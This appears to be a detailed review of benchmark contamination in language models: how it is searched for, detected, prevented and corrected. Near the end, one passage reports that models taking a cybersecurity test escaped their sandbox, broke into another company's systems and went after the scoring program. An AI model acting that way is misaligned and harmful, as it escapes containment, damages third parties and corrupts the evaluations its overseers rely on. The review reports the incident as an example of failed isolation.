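Searching only for the question cannot distinguish input-only contamination from contamination that includes the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) separates the two. On one of its tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 75.8% on clean items, 65.4% on items whose inputs alone appeared online, and 83.4% on items that appeared with their answers. Seeing a question in training is unlikely to lower a model's score on it, so the input-only items were probably harder. Combining the two groups would have partly hidden the higher score on items that appeared with their answers.

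Some matches are harmless common phrases. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports a search of its training data for 8-token matches with seven benchmarks. The search flagged three of 500 mathematics problems, all because of wording such as "find the value of x such that". Removing them lowered the score from 81.2 to 81.0. The search found nothing on the other six benchmarks, and the paper calls one of these results "contamination-free", which is too strong because the search can't detect paraphrases.

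*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that finds some of what exact matching misses by also accepting strings with similar words in place of the originals. Among 2,564 test items, exact 10-token matching flagged 338, and the softer search added 36. The researchers inspected these 36 by hand, because a similar string may be only a shared template. The softer search still depends on similar wording, which many semantic duplicates lack, so the small increase does not show that paraphrases are rare.

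### Search tools and current open models

When developers publish a corpus, outsiders can do the search themselves. *Koala* (2023) presented an early public index for looking up how much of a test occurs in pretraining corpora. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine for much larger collections, which its developers used to check 24 benchmarks. They take 50-character strings starting at each successive word of an item and calculate

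$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings found in the corpus}}{\text{number of strings checked}}$$

An item is clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, suspicious if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if it is 80% or higher. This method checks the whole item, whereas GPT-4's audit checked three random strings. For most tests, however, the search covers only the question, because a short answer such as a single number would match text throughout the corpus. A dirty item may therefore have input-only contamination.

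In the searches described earlier, Dodge and colleagues and *What's In My Big Data?* likewise measured what open corpora contained. Estimating score inflation from such a count requires a model trained on that corpus and that model's score on each item.

Before training, developers of current open models often remove documents that match test items. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, they searched for 8-token matches and gave rare strings more weight than common ones. They scored the question, answer and any passage separately, so a document that copied only the question counted for less than one that copied everything. They removed matches for the 18 benchmarks they report, and they state that the search will miss paraphrases and translations. Their published counts leave out the Arabic corpus and the reasoning data used for fine-tuning, because removal there was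 unfinished.

The number of affected test items matters more for a benchmark score than the share of the corpus that matches them. *FLUX* (2026) found 243 matching documents among about 62 million, or four in a million, a rate the paper calls negligible. But 117 of those documents matched 322 instances from MMLU, which would be about 2% of the test's 14,042 questions if these were all different test questions. The developers removed the matching documents.

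*IronLLM* (2026) searches the pretraining data for weighted 5-token matches and the smaller fine-tuning data for items with similar meanings. The developers count a similar item as contamination only if it has the same meaning and target answer as the test item, and they rescore the model without the flagged test items. Comparing meanings catches paraphrases that string matching misses, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. It also deliberately leaves out independently written practice problems.

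*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares two ways of selecting training data. To check for contamination, the researchers repeated a 13-word search under several earlier rules, rescored their models without the flagged test items, and removed matching text from the training pool. They conclude that contamination does not explain why one selection method did better. These checks rule out copies that the searches could find, but a selection method that favours text resembling the benchmarks could also favour paraphrases and practice problems that the searches could miss.

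## Testing for contamination when the corpus is closed

Outsiders usually can't search the training corpus. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) checked the ten models at the top of one public leaderboard and found that none of the developers had disclosed their training data. Outsiders can still send text to a model and read its output, and some models also return the probability of each token. Several tests use this access to look for signs that the model trained on a test set. They all have to account for the fact that a text can be easy to predict even if the model never trained on it.

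### The order of the test items

Benchmark builders usually publish a test set as a file, with the items in a fixed order. If the order is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should find it no likelier than any other order. A model that did train on it may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

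1. Join the items in their published order and compute the log-probability that the model gives the whole sequence.
2. Shuffle the items and compute the log-probability again, for $m$ different shuffles.
3. Count the shuffles that the model finds likelier than the published order, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{number of likelier shuffles} + 1}{m + 1}$$

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01. When a model is independent of the test set, the published order is one more shuffle and is equally likely to take any rank. Without contamination, the test therefore gives a $\hat{p}$ of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, whatever the model or corpus.

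The test requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning that every order was equally likely when the builders published the file. Numbered items break this condition, and duplicates can too. Neither GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, nor BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical literature, could have trained on MMLU, yet the test flagged 14 of its 57 subject files for at least one of the two models. Oren and colleagues dropped those 14 files, and they urge benchmark builders to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did.

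The basic test can never give a value below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence takes a huge number of shuffles. A second version cuts the file into consecutive pieces, or shards, and shuffles only within each one. For shard $S_i$, it computes

$$s_i = \log p(S_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{\pi}\, \log p(\pi(S_i))$$

where $\pi(S_i)$ is a shuffled copy. A t-test then checks whether the average $s_i$ is above zero. The published order now only has to be likelier than the average shuffle, not likelier than nearly all of them. In exchange, the guarantee becomes approximate.

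To see how many copies of a test set the sharded test needs, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten planted test sets. For the three sets planted once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, which is no evidence of contamination. For the seven planted at least 10 times, every p-value was below $10^{-10}$. In further runs, the threshold was around four copies. In the Hubble experiments, a single copy raised accuracy on some test sets, so contamination can inflate a score without the sharded test detecting it. The sharded test also can't detect items that entered the corpus separately, such as the WikiHow passages behind HellaSwag.

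The test gave little sign of contamination when applied to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on ARC-Easy. With 31 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time, and Oren and colleagues advise caution in interpreting this result.

Even a correct positive result is not evidence of inflated accuracy. The test correctly flagged (p = 0.015) Dubey's model that had trained on unlabelled test texts, but the model's accuracy was not measurably inflated.

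Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, apply the same idea to single multiple-choice questions. Four options can appear in 24 orders, and their method flags a question if the model assigns the highest probability to the published order. They trained Llama 2 on 500 MMLU questions and tested the method on those and 500 others. After one training pass, the method classified 71% of the questions correctly.

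If option order were arbitrary, the method would flag only one in 24 of the other questions, about 4%, but the reported precision and recall imply that it flagged about 20%. Llama 2 may have already trained on some of them, or the published order may often be the natural one, with numbers ascending and "all of the above" last. Ni and colleagues used the method to rank 35 open models by leakage and put the Qwen family highest, but the ranking is hard to trust because the false-alarm rate may differ between models and benchmarks.

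### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method looks at the loss, since a model tends to predict a text better after training on it. But it also predicts easy texts well. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed using only the tokens that the model finds least likely. They reasoned that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model did not expect, and that a text from the training data is less likely to. Their score is

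$$\text{Min-K\% Prob}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $M$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens in text $x$ with the lowest probabilities. A score closer to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. They set $k$ to 20.

Suppose two texts have ten tokens each, so $M$ contains two tokens for each text. In the first text, the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Their logarithms are −2.30 and −3.00, which average to a score of −2.65. In the second, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.002, and the score is −5.41. An auditor with a threshold of −4 would conclude that the model had trained on the first text but not the second. But a weather report written after training could also score −2.65 if it consisted of stock phrases.

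Researchers usually report the accuracy of such methods as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues tested their method, Min-K% Prob, on WikiMIA, a set they built from Wikipedia pages about events. The seen pages were from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 onwards. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain loss.

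### Telling old texts from new ones

Old and new Wikipedia pages differ in many ways, so it is possible to tell them apart without a language model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did so with a simple classifier based on which words a page contains. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's seen pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. The best published method that queried a model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Just checking the dates mentioned in a page identified 52.3%.

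Das and colleagues found similar flaws in all eight datasets they examined. One dataset compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, to keep the two groups as similar as possible. Even there, classifying papers by word choice worked slightly better than the best published method. A good score on any of these datasets is therefore no evidence that a method detects training data.

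A fair test of a method for detecting training data needs seen and unseen texts from the same source and period. The Pythia models allow such a test because they were trained on the Pile, an open corpus, except for a test portion that its builders set aside. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) used this split to test five methods. None reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code. On Wikipedia text, Min-K% Prob scored 0.52 for the largest model, where 0.5 is chance. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) reports AUCs near 0.4 for Min-K% Prob on two parts of the Pile, which means that it ranked unseen texts above seen ones more often than not.

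Duan and colleagues give two main explanations. The models had trained on each text only about once, in a very large corpus, which leaves little trace. The unseen texts also overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in an unseen Wikipedia text appeared there. The methods also confidently classified a training text as unseen after the researchers changed a few of its tokens, so an edited copy of a test item could escape detection.

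Fu and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and identified eight assumptions behind the methods, such as that a model gives higher probabilities to texts it was trained on and that it can reproduce them. Their experiments and earlier work showed that six of the eight can fail. On pretraining data, the methods they tried performed close to guessing. Results on fine-tuning data varied widely, but the best AUC on one medical dataset was 0.994. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for a test set that leaked into the last stage of training, where a model may train on the same items several times.

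### A much more expensive attack

These methods may fail only because they use little compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried a method far beyond an outsider's budget. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, each on a random half of a dataset. For every text, they could then compare the target model's loss with the losses of models that had trained on the text and models that had not.

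The attack did only slightly better than guessing. On models trained once through the usual amount of data for their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. The AUC was higher when models trained on the same data more often. For one small model, replacing one pass over a dataset with two passes over half of it raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The later version of the paper, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many verdicts on individual texts were no more stable than a coin flip, because they depended on random variation in training.

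Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that even a good attack is not proof. To show that a low loss on a text is suspicious, an accuser must know how often the model would have a loss that low if it had not trained on the text. Finding out would require retraining the model without the text many times, which outsiders cannot do. Measuring false alarms on newer texts has the same problem as WikiMIA. Unpublished drafts by the same author are not a safe substitute either, because other people may quote or discuss the published text, and the model may have trained on what they wrote.

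Contamination can be tested without seeing the corpus if someone makes a random choice before the model is trained. Suppose an author picks one text at random from $N$ equally suitable alternatives and publishes only that text. If the model is unaffected by the choice, the chance that the published text is among the $k$ that the model rates most likely is at most $k/N$, whatever else the corpus contains. The exchangeability test works for the same reason, provided the benchmark's builders shuffled the items at random.

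### Detection from generated text alone

Many leading models do not return token probabilities, which rules out Min-K% Prob and the exchangeability test. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result in favour of detection, using a method that needs only the model's next token. They ask the model for the same token twice, once with only the preceding text and once with extracts from similar documents in the same dataset added before it. The extracts should help the model predict unfamiliar text, because they show its style and vocabulary, but are more likely to hinder prediction of memorised text.

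The score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. In one patent text from a model's training data, the extracts corrected 2 predictions and made 11 worse, for a score of 11/13, or 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, they corrected 10 and made 1 worse, for a score of 0.09. Across 11 open models, the method distinguished whole datasets used in training from datasets that were not, with an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.599 for Min-K% Prob. The audit takes at most 3,200 queries per dataset.

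Pooling many documents helps because weak evidence from each can add up. But the unseen datasets all date from after the models' training data, so the method may partly be separating old text from new, a limitation that Lau and colleagues acknowledge. The score also depends on how predictable the text is. Extracts can spoil a prediction only if it was right to begin with, so a new but highly predictable dataset might look contaminated. Lau and colleagues also tried the method on closed commercial models and describe those results as mainly exploratory.

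A more direct approach is the completion test, in which the model has to finish a test item from its first part. Golchin and colleagues used it on GPT-4. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word. For problems newer than the model, the figure was near zero. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) re-examines Wu and colleagues' work.

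Anand measured how often completion tests for contamination give false positives. He ran seven open models on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition held after all of them had been trained. The models completed none of the problems exactly when given the first 40% or 60% of the text, but completed 6.2% when given the first 80%, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" was left.

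A looser criterion, which accepts completions that closely resemble the original, is less reliable. By that criterion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 22.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Anand then counted only the problems that models from other families could not complete, which left 11.4% for this model and 0.6% to 1.6% for the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family. This is good evidence that the model had memorised part of the test, because the other models should also be able to complete problems that are easy to guess.

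A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Two of the seven models were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math models on a stronger system's outputs. They recalled almost nothing that other families could not also complete, although the larger one was fine-tuned from the model that had recited 54.6% of the problems. Fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems but not to answer them. Anand presents this as a possibility, since he did not measure how much contamination had raised either model's score.

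### Comparing scores on old and new items

None of these tests measures accuracy. An outsider who wants to know whether a score is inflated can compare it with the same model's score on similar items that it has not seen. The difference between the two is

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \text{inflation} + d$$

where $d$ is how much better the model would have done on the old items than on the new ones without any contamination. The whole method depends on keeping $d$ small or estimating it.

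One option is to write a new test that closely imitates the old one. For GSM1k (2024), researchers at the data company Scale AI had people write about 1,200 school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K. They matched the two tests on how many problems people could solve, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families showed a consistent drop. The leading models of the time showed little or none. The matching makes a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but a small one could still explain a gap of one or two points.

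Models known to be clean can help estimate $d$. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old test and 82% on the new one, while a clean model scores 75% and 70%. If the difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same amount, it accounts for 5 points of the first model's 8-point drop, and contamination accounts for the other 3. That assumption is doubtful when the models differ greatly in ability, since both tests may be easy for a strong model.

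Altering the original items takes less work than writing new ones. A tester can change the phrasing, the numbers or the order of the options and check whether accuracy drops. This works well for detecting pure recitation. For example, the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH failed almost completely on altered problems.

For more capable models, the results are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues cite Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who found that language models do better at arithmetic with numbers common in their pretraining data. Accuracy may therefore fall simply because the new numbers are rarer. A steady score is also weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because the models that Yang and colleagues trained on reworded tests did very well on the original wording.

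The third option is to test the model on items newer than its training data. Li and Flanigan did this for classification tasks in 2023. According to Fu and colleagues, Ranaldi and colleagues (2024) also found that OpenAI's models did better on benchmarks released before the models than on later ones. But Fu and colleagues also cite work on code generation in which models did not necessarily do worse on newer benchmarks. That could mean that the older scores were not inflated, or that the newer benchmarks were easier.

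Changes in content can distort the comparison in either direction, as with the rain gauges, where the later weather was easier to forecast. A recent date also does not guarantee that an item is new. Anand notes that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the competition. Schaeffer and colleagues mention that models that can search the web may find the answers during the test.

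### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A contaminated benchmark may have other faults too. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems from public code repositories, and automated tests check whether a model has fixed each one. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

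These two faults can make each other worse. If a test accepts only one particular fix, a model that has memorized that fix will score higher on the problem than a model that solves it correctly in a different way. Comparing scores on old and new problems would not separate the two effects unless the new problems had equally strict tests.

### Seen, memorised or inflated

Researchers without access to the corpus can find evidence for three separate claims: that the model saw the test data, that it memorised them, or that they raised its score. The exchangeability test addresses only the first claim. Membership inference is also meant to show whether the model saw the data, but its errors are too frequent and too hard to measure for it to serve as proof.

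A model can train on a text without memorising it. Bordt and colleagues' models forgot test questions they had seen many times in training. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their attack could identify a training text and how easily they could get the model to reproduce it. A long exact completion that other model families cannot produce is much better evidence of memorisation than a low loss.

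Memorisation does not always raise the score. Magar and Schwartz's BERT, for example, gained almost nothing from some of the labels it had memorised. A score can also rise for reasons other than recall. When Olmo 3 was trained on half of the MuSR mysteries, it improved just as much on the other half.

The MuSR result also shows a limit of comparing old and new items. The comparison would have found no gap. That would be the right result for predicting how the model will do on more mysteries of the same kind, but it would not show whether a few labelled examples were enough to teach the task.

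## Keeping test data out, and planting some to measure the effect

Outsiders have to look for contamination after training, when the evidence is often weak. Developers can prevent some of it before training, or plant test items in the training data to measure the effect.

### Filtering the corpus against named benchmarks

Developers usually keep test data out by filtering the corpus before training. They list the benchmarks they intend to report, choose a rule for what counts as a match, and remove whatever matches. This requires one search of the corpus and removes a little text. Developers then know that the corpus holds no copy of the listed tests that the rule would recognise.

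Filters miss most reworded test items. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried published filters on their semantic duplicates, Anthropic's filter for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.78% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.04% of the MBPP pairs, and Olmo 3's filter removed 5.83% and 0.10%. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which may have removed the easiest pairs to catch before the search began.

The filter has to cover every stage of training, as the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data showed. It also can't remove contamination from a model that the developer took from someone else. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats a model as contaminated if it builds on the weights or outputs of a contaminated model.

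Filtering protects only the benchmarks on the list. A benchmark that becomes popular next year may already be in the corpus, or its makers may write it from web pages in the corpus.

### Freezing the corpus before anyone writes the test

A developer can instead fix the data for every stage of training first, then use only tests written afterwards. This avoids having to search the training data for test items, because the data can't contain them in any wording unless the test writers took them from older material.

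Researchers have to write a new test for each generation of models, because the next model's corpus may include this year's test. Jacovi and colleagues call this an expensive game of cat and mouse.

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedies fail to stop it, and several kinds survive a freeze. The corpus may contain the documents the question writers used. Events that the model is asked to predict must also come after the freeze, because the training data may otherwise include their outcomes. New items can follow a template that the model was trained on thousands of times. A model with web access can look up the answers during the test.

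### Training a matched model without the test data

To measure how much contamination inflates few-shot accuracy, the developer has to train an otherwise identical model on a corpus that excludes the test data by design. A filter or a freeze does not measure this inflation.

This doubles the cost of training unless the developer uses a smaller model or repeats only part of the run. Kocyigit and colleagues reduced the cost by continuing from saved checkpoints, and Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai, a forecasting model that was small compared with language models. Singh trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a finished model. Exposure still raised accuracy when Singh reworded the tasks or changed their surface details while keeping their structure. But adapters show the effect of exposure at the end of training, when the model has no time to forget the test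 data.

The comparison also fails if the held-out corpus still contains test data. If only exact copies are removed and many semantic duplicates remain, the second model is contaminated too, and the measured inflation will be too low. Spiesberger and colleagues say that true hold-out, a strict separation that outsiders can verify on open data, "has never been tried" for language models. Image researchers who pretrain only on the base classes of miniImageNet come close to this, but 64 labelled classes are much easier to check than a copy of the web.

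Two training runs can also differ by chance, so a one-point gap between single runs is weak evidence of inflation. Repeating both runs doubles the compute again.

### Keeping the test private

A private test can stay out of the training data of future models as well as current ones, because web crawlers can't collect items that never leave the evaluator's computers. However, the evaluator must then run every evaluation. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST keeps the test data from developers, and the programme starts with vision-language models in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

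If the developer offers a model only through an API, a service that answers queries over the internet, the first evaluation sends the test to the developer's servers, which can log all of it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with the SAT, the American university entrance exam, where students remember little of the test. Jacovi and colleagues advise evaluators not to send test data unless the company offers a way to exclude it from training.

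Few-shot tests leak more than zero-shot ones because each prompt contains solved examples as well as a question. If the tester draws those examples from the test items and redraws them for every prompt, the log of prompts will gradually accumulate labelled test data.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to trust. Outsiders can't check the answers for mistakes, and the evaluator may sell services to the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions and answers private while publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. This helps, but outsiders still couldn't find errors in the answer key. OpenAI could find the bad tests in SWE-bench Verified because that benchmark was public.

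Isolation can fail too. Angulo and colleagues describe how models taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI first said that the breach had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack was aimed at the scoring program.

### What benchmark makers can do

Benchmark makers can mark a published test with a canary string, a unique run of characters that appears in every file. A developer can then discard any document that contains the string, even without having heard of the benchmark. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. Results have been poor. Jacovi and colleagues note that OpenAI could not use BIG-bench for GPT-4 because of contamination. A later post, *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, lists five models that can reproduce a canary string, including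 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The string must have appeared somewhere in each model's training data, though possibly in a discussion of canary strings rather than in a test file.

According to the post, Google chooses to search for the text of benchmark questions rather than filter by canary string, and so misses benchmarks it didn't think of. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. Each method catches questions the other misses, and the commenter would use both.

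Jacovi and colleagues suggest uploading the test as an encrypted archive with the password beside it, so that keeping it out of the training data doesn't depend on the developer filtering it. A researcher can open the archive in seconds, but a crawler collects only encrypted data. Ordinary compression is not enough because some crawling systems unpack files automatically. Putting the test behind a gated page that blocks crawlers has a similar effect. Neither method stops a careless user from reposting the test in plain text, so Jacovi and colleagues also recommend a licence that forbids distributing altered versions. They assume that developers want clean tests, since anyone who wants to cheat can read the password.

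They give the same advice for the solved examples in few-shot prompts, since new ones take little work to write. Researchers print popular prompts in papers and reuse them for years, so a model may have trained on the same examples many times. Its score with a famous prompt may therefore poorly predict its score with a user's own examples.

A watermark can reveal contamination that these measures fail to prevent. The benchmark's maker uses a language model to reword the questions, adding a hidden statistical pattern that depends on a secret key, and then checks whether a trained model has picked up the pattern. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports a p-value below 0.001 when contamination had inflated accuracy on ARC-Easy by only 5%, in models with 1 billion parameters. This p-value is the probability that a clean model would show a pattern at least that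 strong. The paper incorrectly describes it as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean.

### Why withholding the labels is not enough

Many benchmark makers publish the test inputs and keep the labels on a server that returns only a score. Dubey's text classifiers gained little from unlabelled test texts, so this would largely protect the modest claim about new items if the labels stayed out of the corpus. But the labels may also be available elsewhere. If the inputs are film reviews from a website, for example, the star ratings are still on that website. Jacovi and colleagues advise makers to discard items whose original page gives away the answer, and to publish the original context of the rest so that others can check.

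A developer's annotators may also supply the missing labels if they label the published inputs without knowing that the inputs belong to a benchmark. Or a language model may answer the inputs, and another model may then train on its answers.

Researchers often avoid hidden-label servers. Jacovi and colleagues randomly picked five datasets with leaderboards and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had cited the dataset without submitting results. These developers had instead used the development set, a separate set of items for use while building a model, which the servers traditionally don't protect.

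Withholding the labels also can't make a class new to a model that has trained on its pictures.

### Planting test items at known rates

Wei and colleagues propose that developers accept some contamination and prepare to correct for it by spiking the corpus. Before training, the developer picks test items at random, adds them to the corpus in known amounts, and keeps others out. As in Hubble, random selection keeps differences in difficulty from being mistaken for the effect of memorisation.

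After training, the planted and unplanted items serve to calibrate a memorisation predictor. This takes a membership inference score $s$, such as a variant of Min-K% Prob, and converts it into a probability that the model trained on the item:

$$m = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit the known items, a procedure called Platt scaling. A second predictor estimates $c$, the probability that the model would have answered correctly if it had not seen the item. Wei and colleagues built this predictor by fitting another language model's confidence in the right answer to results on clean items.

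There are four ways to estimate the uncontaminated score. In the formulas below, $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The last two columns apply them to the earlier test of 1,000 items, in which the model got 80% of 300 contaminated items right and 60% of 700 clean ones. Without contamination, it would have got either 75% or 50% of the 300 right, for a true score of 64.5% or 57%. We assume both predictors are perfect.

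| Estimator | Formula | True score 64.5% | True score 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ | 66% | 66% |
| Inverse weighting | $\frac{\sum_i (1-m_i)\,y_i}{\sum_i (1-m_i)}$ | 60% | 60% |
| Imputation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$ | 64.5% | 57% |
| Combined | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\right]$ | 64.5% | 57% |

Inverse weighting gives suspect items less weight. With a perfect predictor, it drops all 300 contaminated items and returns the 60% score on the clean items, however hard the dropped items were. When the true score is 64.5%, this estimate is worse than the uncorrected score.

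The combined estimator uses the model's actual answers on the clean items and predictions on the contaminated ones, which gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 75 = 64.5. If the predictions for the 300 contaminated items are 5 points too high, the estimate is 1.5 points too high. The imputation estimator uses predictions for all 1,000 items, so a 5-point error throughout would move it by 5 points.

An imperfect detector adds a further error. In an experiment by Chai and colleagues, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of clean items missed about 14% of contaminated ones. At those rates, dropping the flagged items in this example would leave 630 clean and 42 contaminated items, and the model would score about 61% on them. Chai and colleagues prove that missed items keep a filtered score inflated, but the difference in difficulty has a larger effect here.

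### How well the corrections worked

Wei and colleagues tested the estimators on a Hubble pair with 8 billion parameters, using the clean twin's score as the true score. They repeatedly drew tests of 500 items, 30% of which were contaminated. The table shows the root-mean-square error on MMLU in percentage points. For the last three columns, they chose contaminated items that had 64 or 256 copies and were easy, medium or hard for the clean twin.

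| Estimator | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Inverse weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The combined estimator did best in three of the six settings, and with randomly chosen items at high doses it cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. But when the contaminated items were easy, it raised the error from half a point to 11 points. A developer would not know which kind of items had been contaminated, and easy ones are a realistic possibility if famous questions get copied most. The ranking also varied by test. On PopQA at the highest doses, imputation had an error of 1.4 points and the combined estimator 9.1.

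Spiking was more reliable than guessing a threshold. Wei and colleagues adapted the method of Aaditya Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, which picks the threshold that makes contamination look most influential. The adapted method typically marked about 60% of items as contaminated when the true share was 30%. On PIQA and HellaSwag with randomly chosen items, it was less accurate than making no correction.

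About 10 known items were enough to calibrate the memorisation predictor, since Platt scaling fits only two numbers. Planted Wikipedia passages also worked at the highest doses on MMLU, where calibrating on them left an error of 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 when calibrating on MMLU itself. But at a dose of one copy, calibrating on the Wikipedia passages raised the error on HellaSwag from 0.9 points to 5.7.

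Test items that appeared only once were the hardest to detect. The best detection scores had an AUC between 0.53 and 0.56 on MMLU, WinoGrande and PopQA, barely better than chance. Even comparing the model with its clean twin, which no developer would normally have, raised the AUC to at most 0.60 on any of the five tests. Missing single copies has limited practical effect, since they also inflated test scores the least.

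The correctness predictor needs far more data than the memorisation predictor. Imputation took several hundred items to match inverse weighting, and the errors in the table come from calibration with about 4,000 items per dataset. A developer who can keep 400 items out of the corpus could score the model on those directly, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with about 15 points for 10 items. Spiking therefore has its clearest advantage when clean items are scarce, but only the simpler inverse-weighting correction is available then.

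### What the simulation leaves out

All the contamination in Hubble is exact copies, so the corrections may fail on paraphrases, which can teach a model the answer without making the test's own wording much more probable. The two models also sometimes disagree on items that neither has seen. Wei and colleagues removed this source of error by taking the answers to clean items from the clean twin.

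The share of contaminated items was always 30%, but in practice nobody knows the share. If half the calibration items were planted, a certain score might mean an 80% chance of contamination. In a test with only 2% of its items contaminated, the same score would mean a chance of about 8%. A developer who used the 80% figure would correct many items that needed no correction.

For a few-shot score, the developer would also have to calibrate the correctness predictor with solved examples in the prompt, because those examples change which questions a clean model answers correctly.

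Spiking needs the developer's cooperation, but Wei and colleagues report that the team behind the open model Apertus has already planted texts to study memorisation. If developers published what they had planted, outside auditors could do the calibration themselves.

### Correcting the model while it answers

Chai and colleagues try to suppress memorised answers during the test, with no planted items. Their method leaves the question unchanged but slightly alters its embedding $e(x)$, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. A small network chooses the change $\delta(x)$ for each question. They train this network to minimise

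$$\text{KL}\left(f_{\text{con}}(e(x)+\delta(x))\ \|\ f_{\text{ref}}(e(x))\right)$$

together with a second term that stabilises training. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $f_{\text{con}}$ is the contaminated model, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, here the same model before the contaminated fine-tuning. No number in the embedding may change by more than 0.001. The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, in per cent, after training had repeated each leaked item three times.

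| Model | Items | Clean model | Contaminated model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Leaked | 47.4 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3 | Not leaked | 45.2 | 92.8 | 55.3 |
| Mistral | Leaked | 28.7 | 97.6 | 53.3 |
| Mistral | Not leaked | 26.9 | 86.1 | 56.5 |

The correction removed most of the inflation for Llama 3 and somewhat under two thirds of it for Mistral, but it also lowered scores on items that had never leaked. Before the correction, the contaminated Llama 3 answered 92.8% of those items correctly, so it had learned something that works on TruthfulQA in general, much as Olmo 3 did on MuSR. The uncorrected 92.8% was therefore the right figure for predicting accuracy on further TruthfulQA questions, though the corrected score is closer to what the model could do without practice on the test.

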